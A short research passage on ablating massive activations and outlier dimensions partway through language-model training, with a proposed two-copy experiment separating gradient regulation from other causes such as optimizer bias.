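Removing an outlier partway through training could test whether outliers mainly help training. McClendon and colleagues took a copy of a partly trained model, set the weights that write a massive activation to zero, and continued training. The model rebuilt the activation. They used an unchanged copy as a control because the activation also changes during normal training.

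The proposed extension repeats this on an outlier dimension in two copies of the model. One copy continues training as before, while the other also weakens gradients in the backward pass by as much as the outlier would have. If only the first copy rebuilds the outlier, the outlier's main role is probably to regulate gradients, as Chen and colleagues propose for massive activations. If both rebuild it equally, it must have some other cause, such as a benefit in the forward pass or a bias in the optimizer. Adam's running averages retain information from before the change, so researchers should reset them in all copies, including the control.
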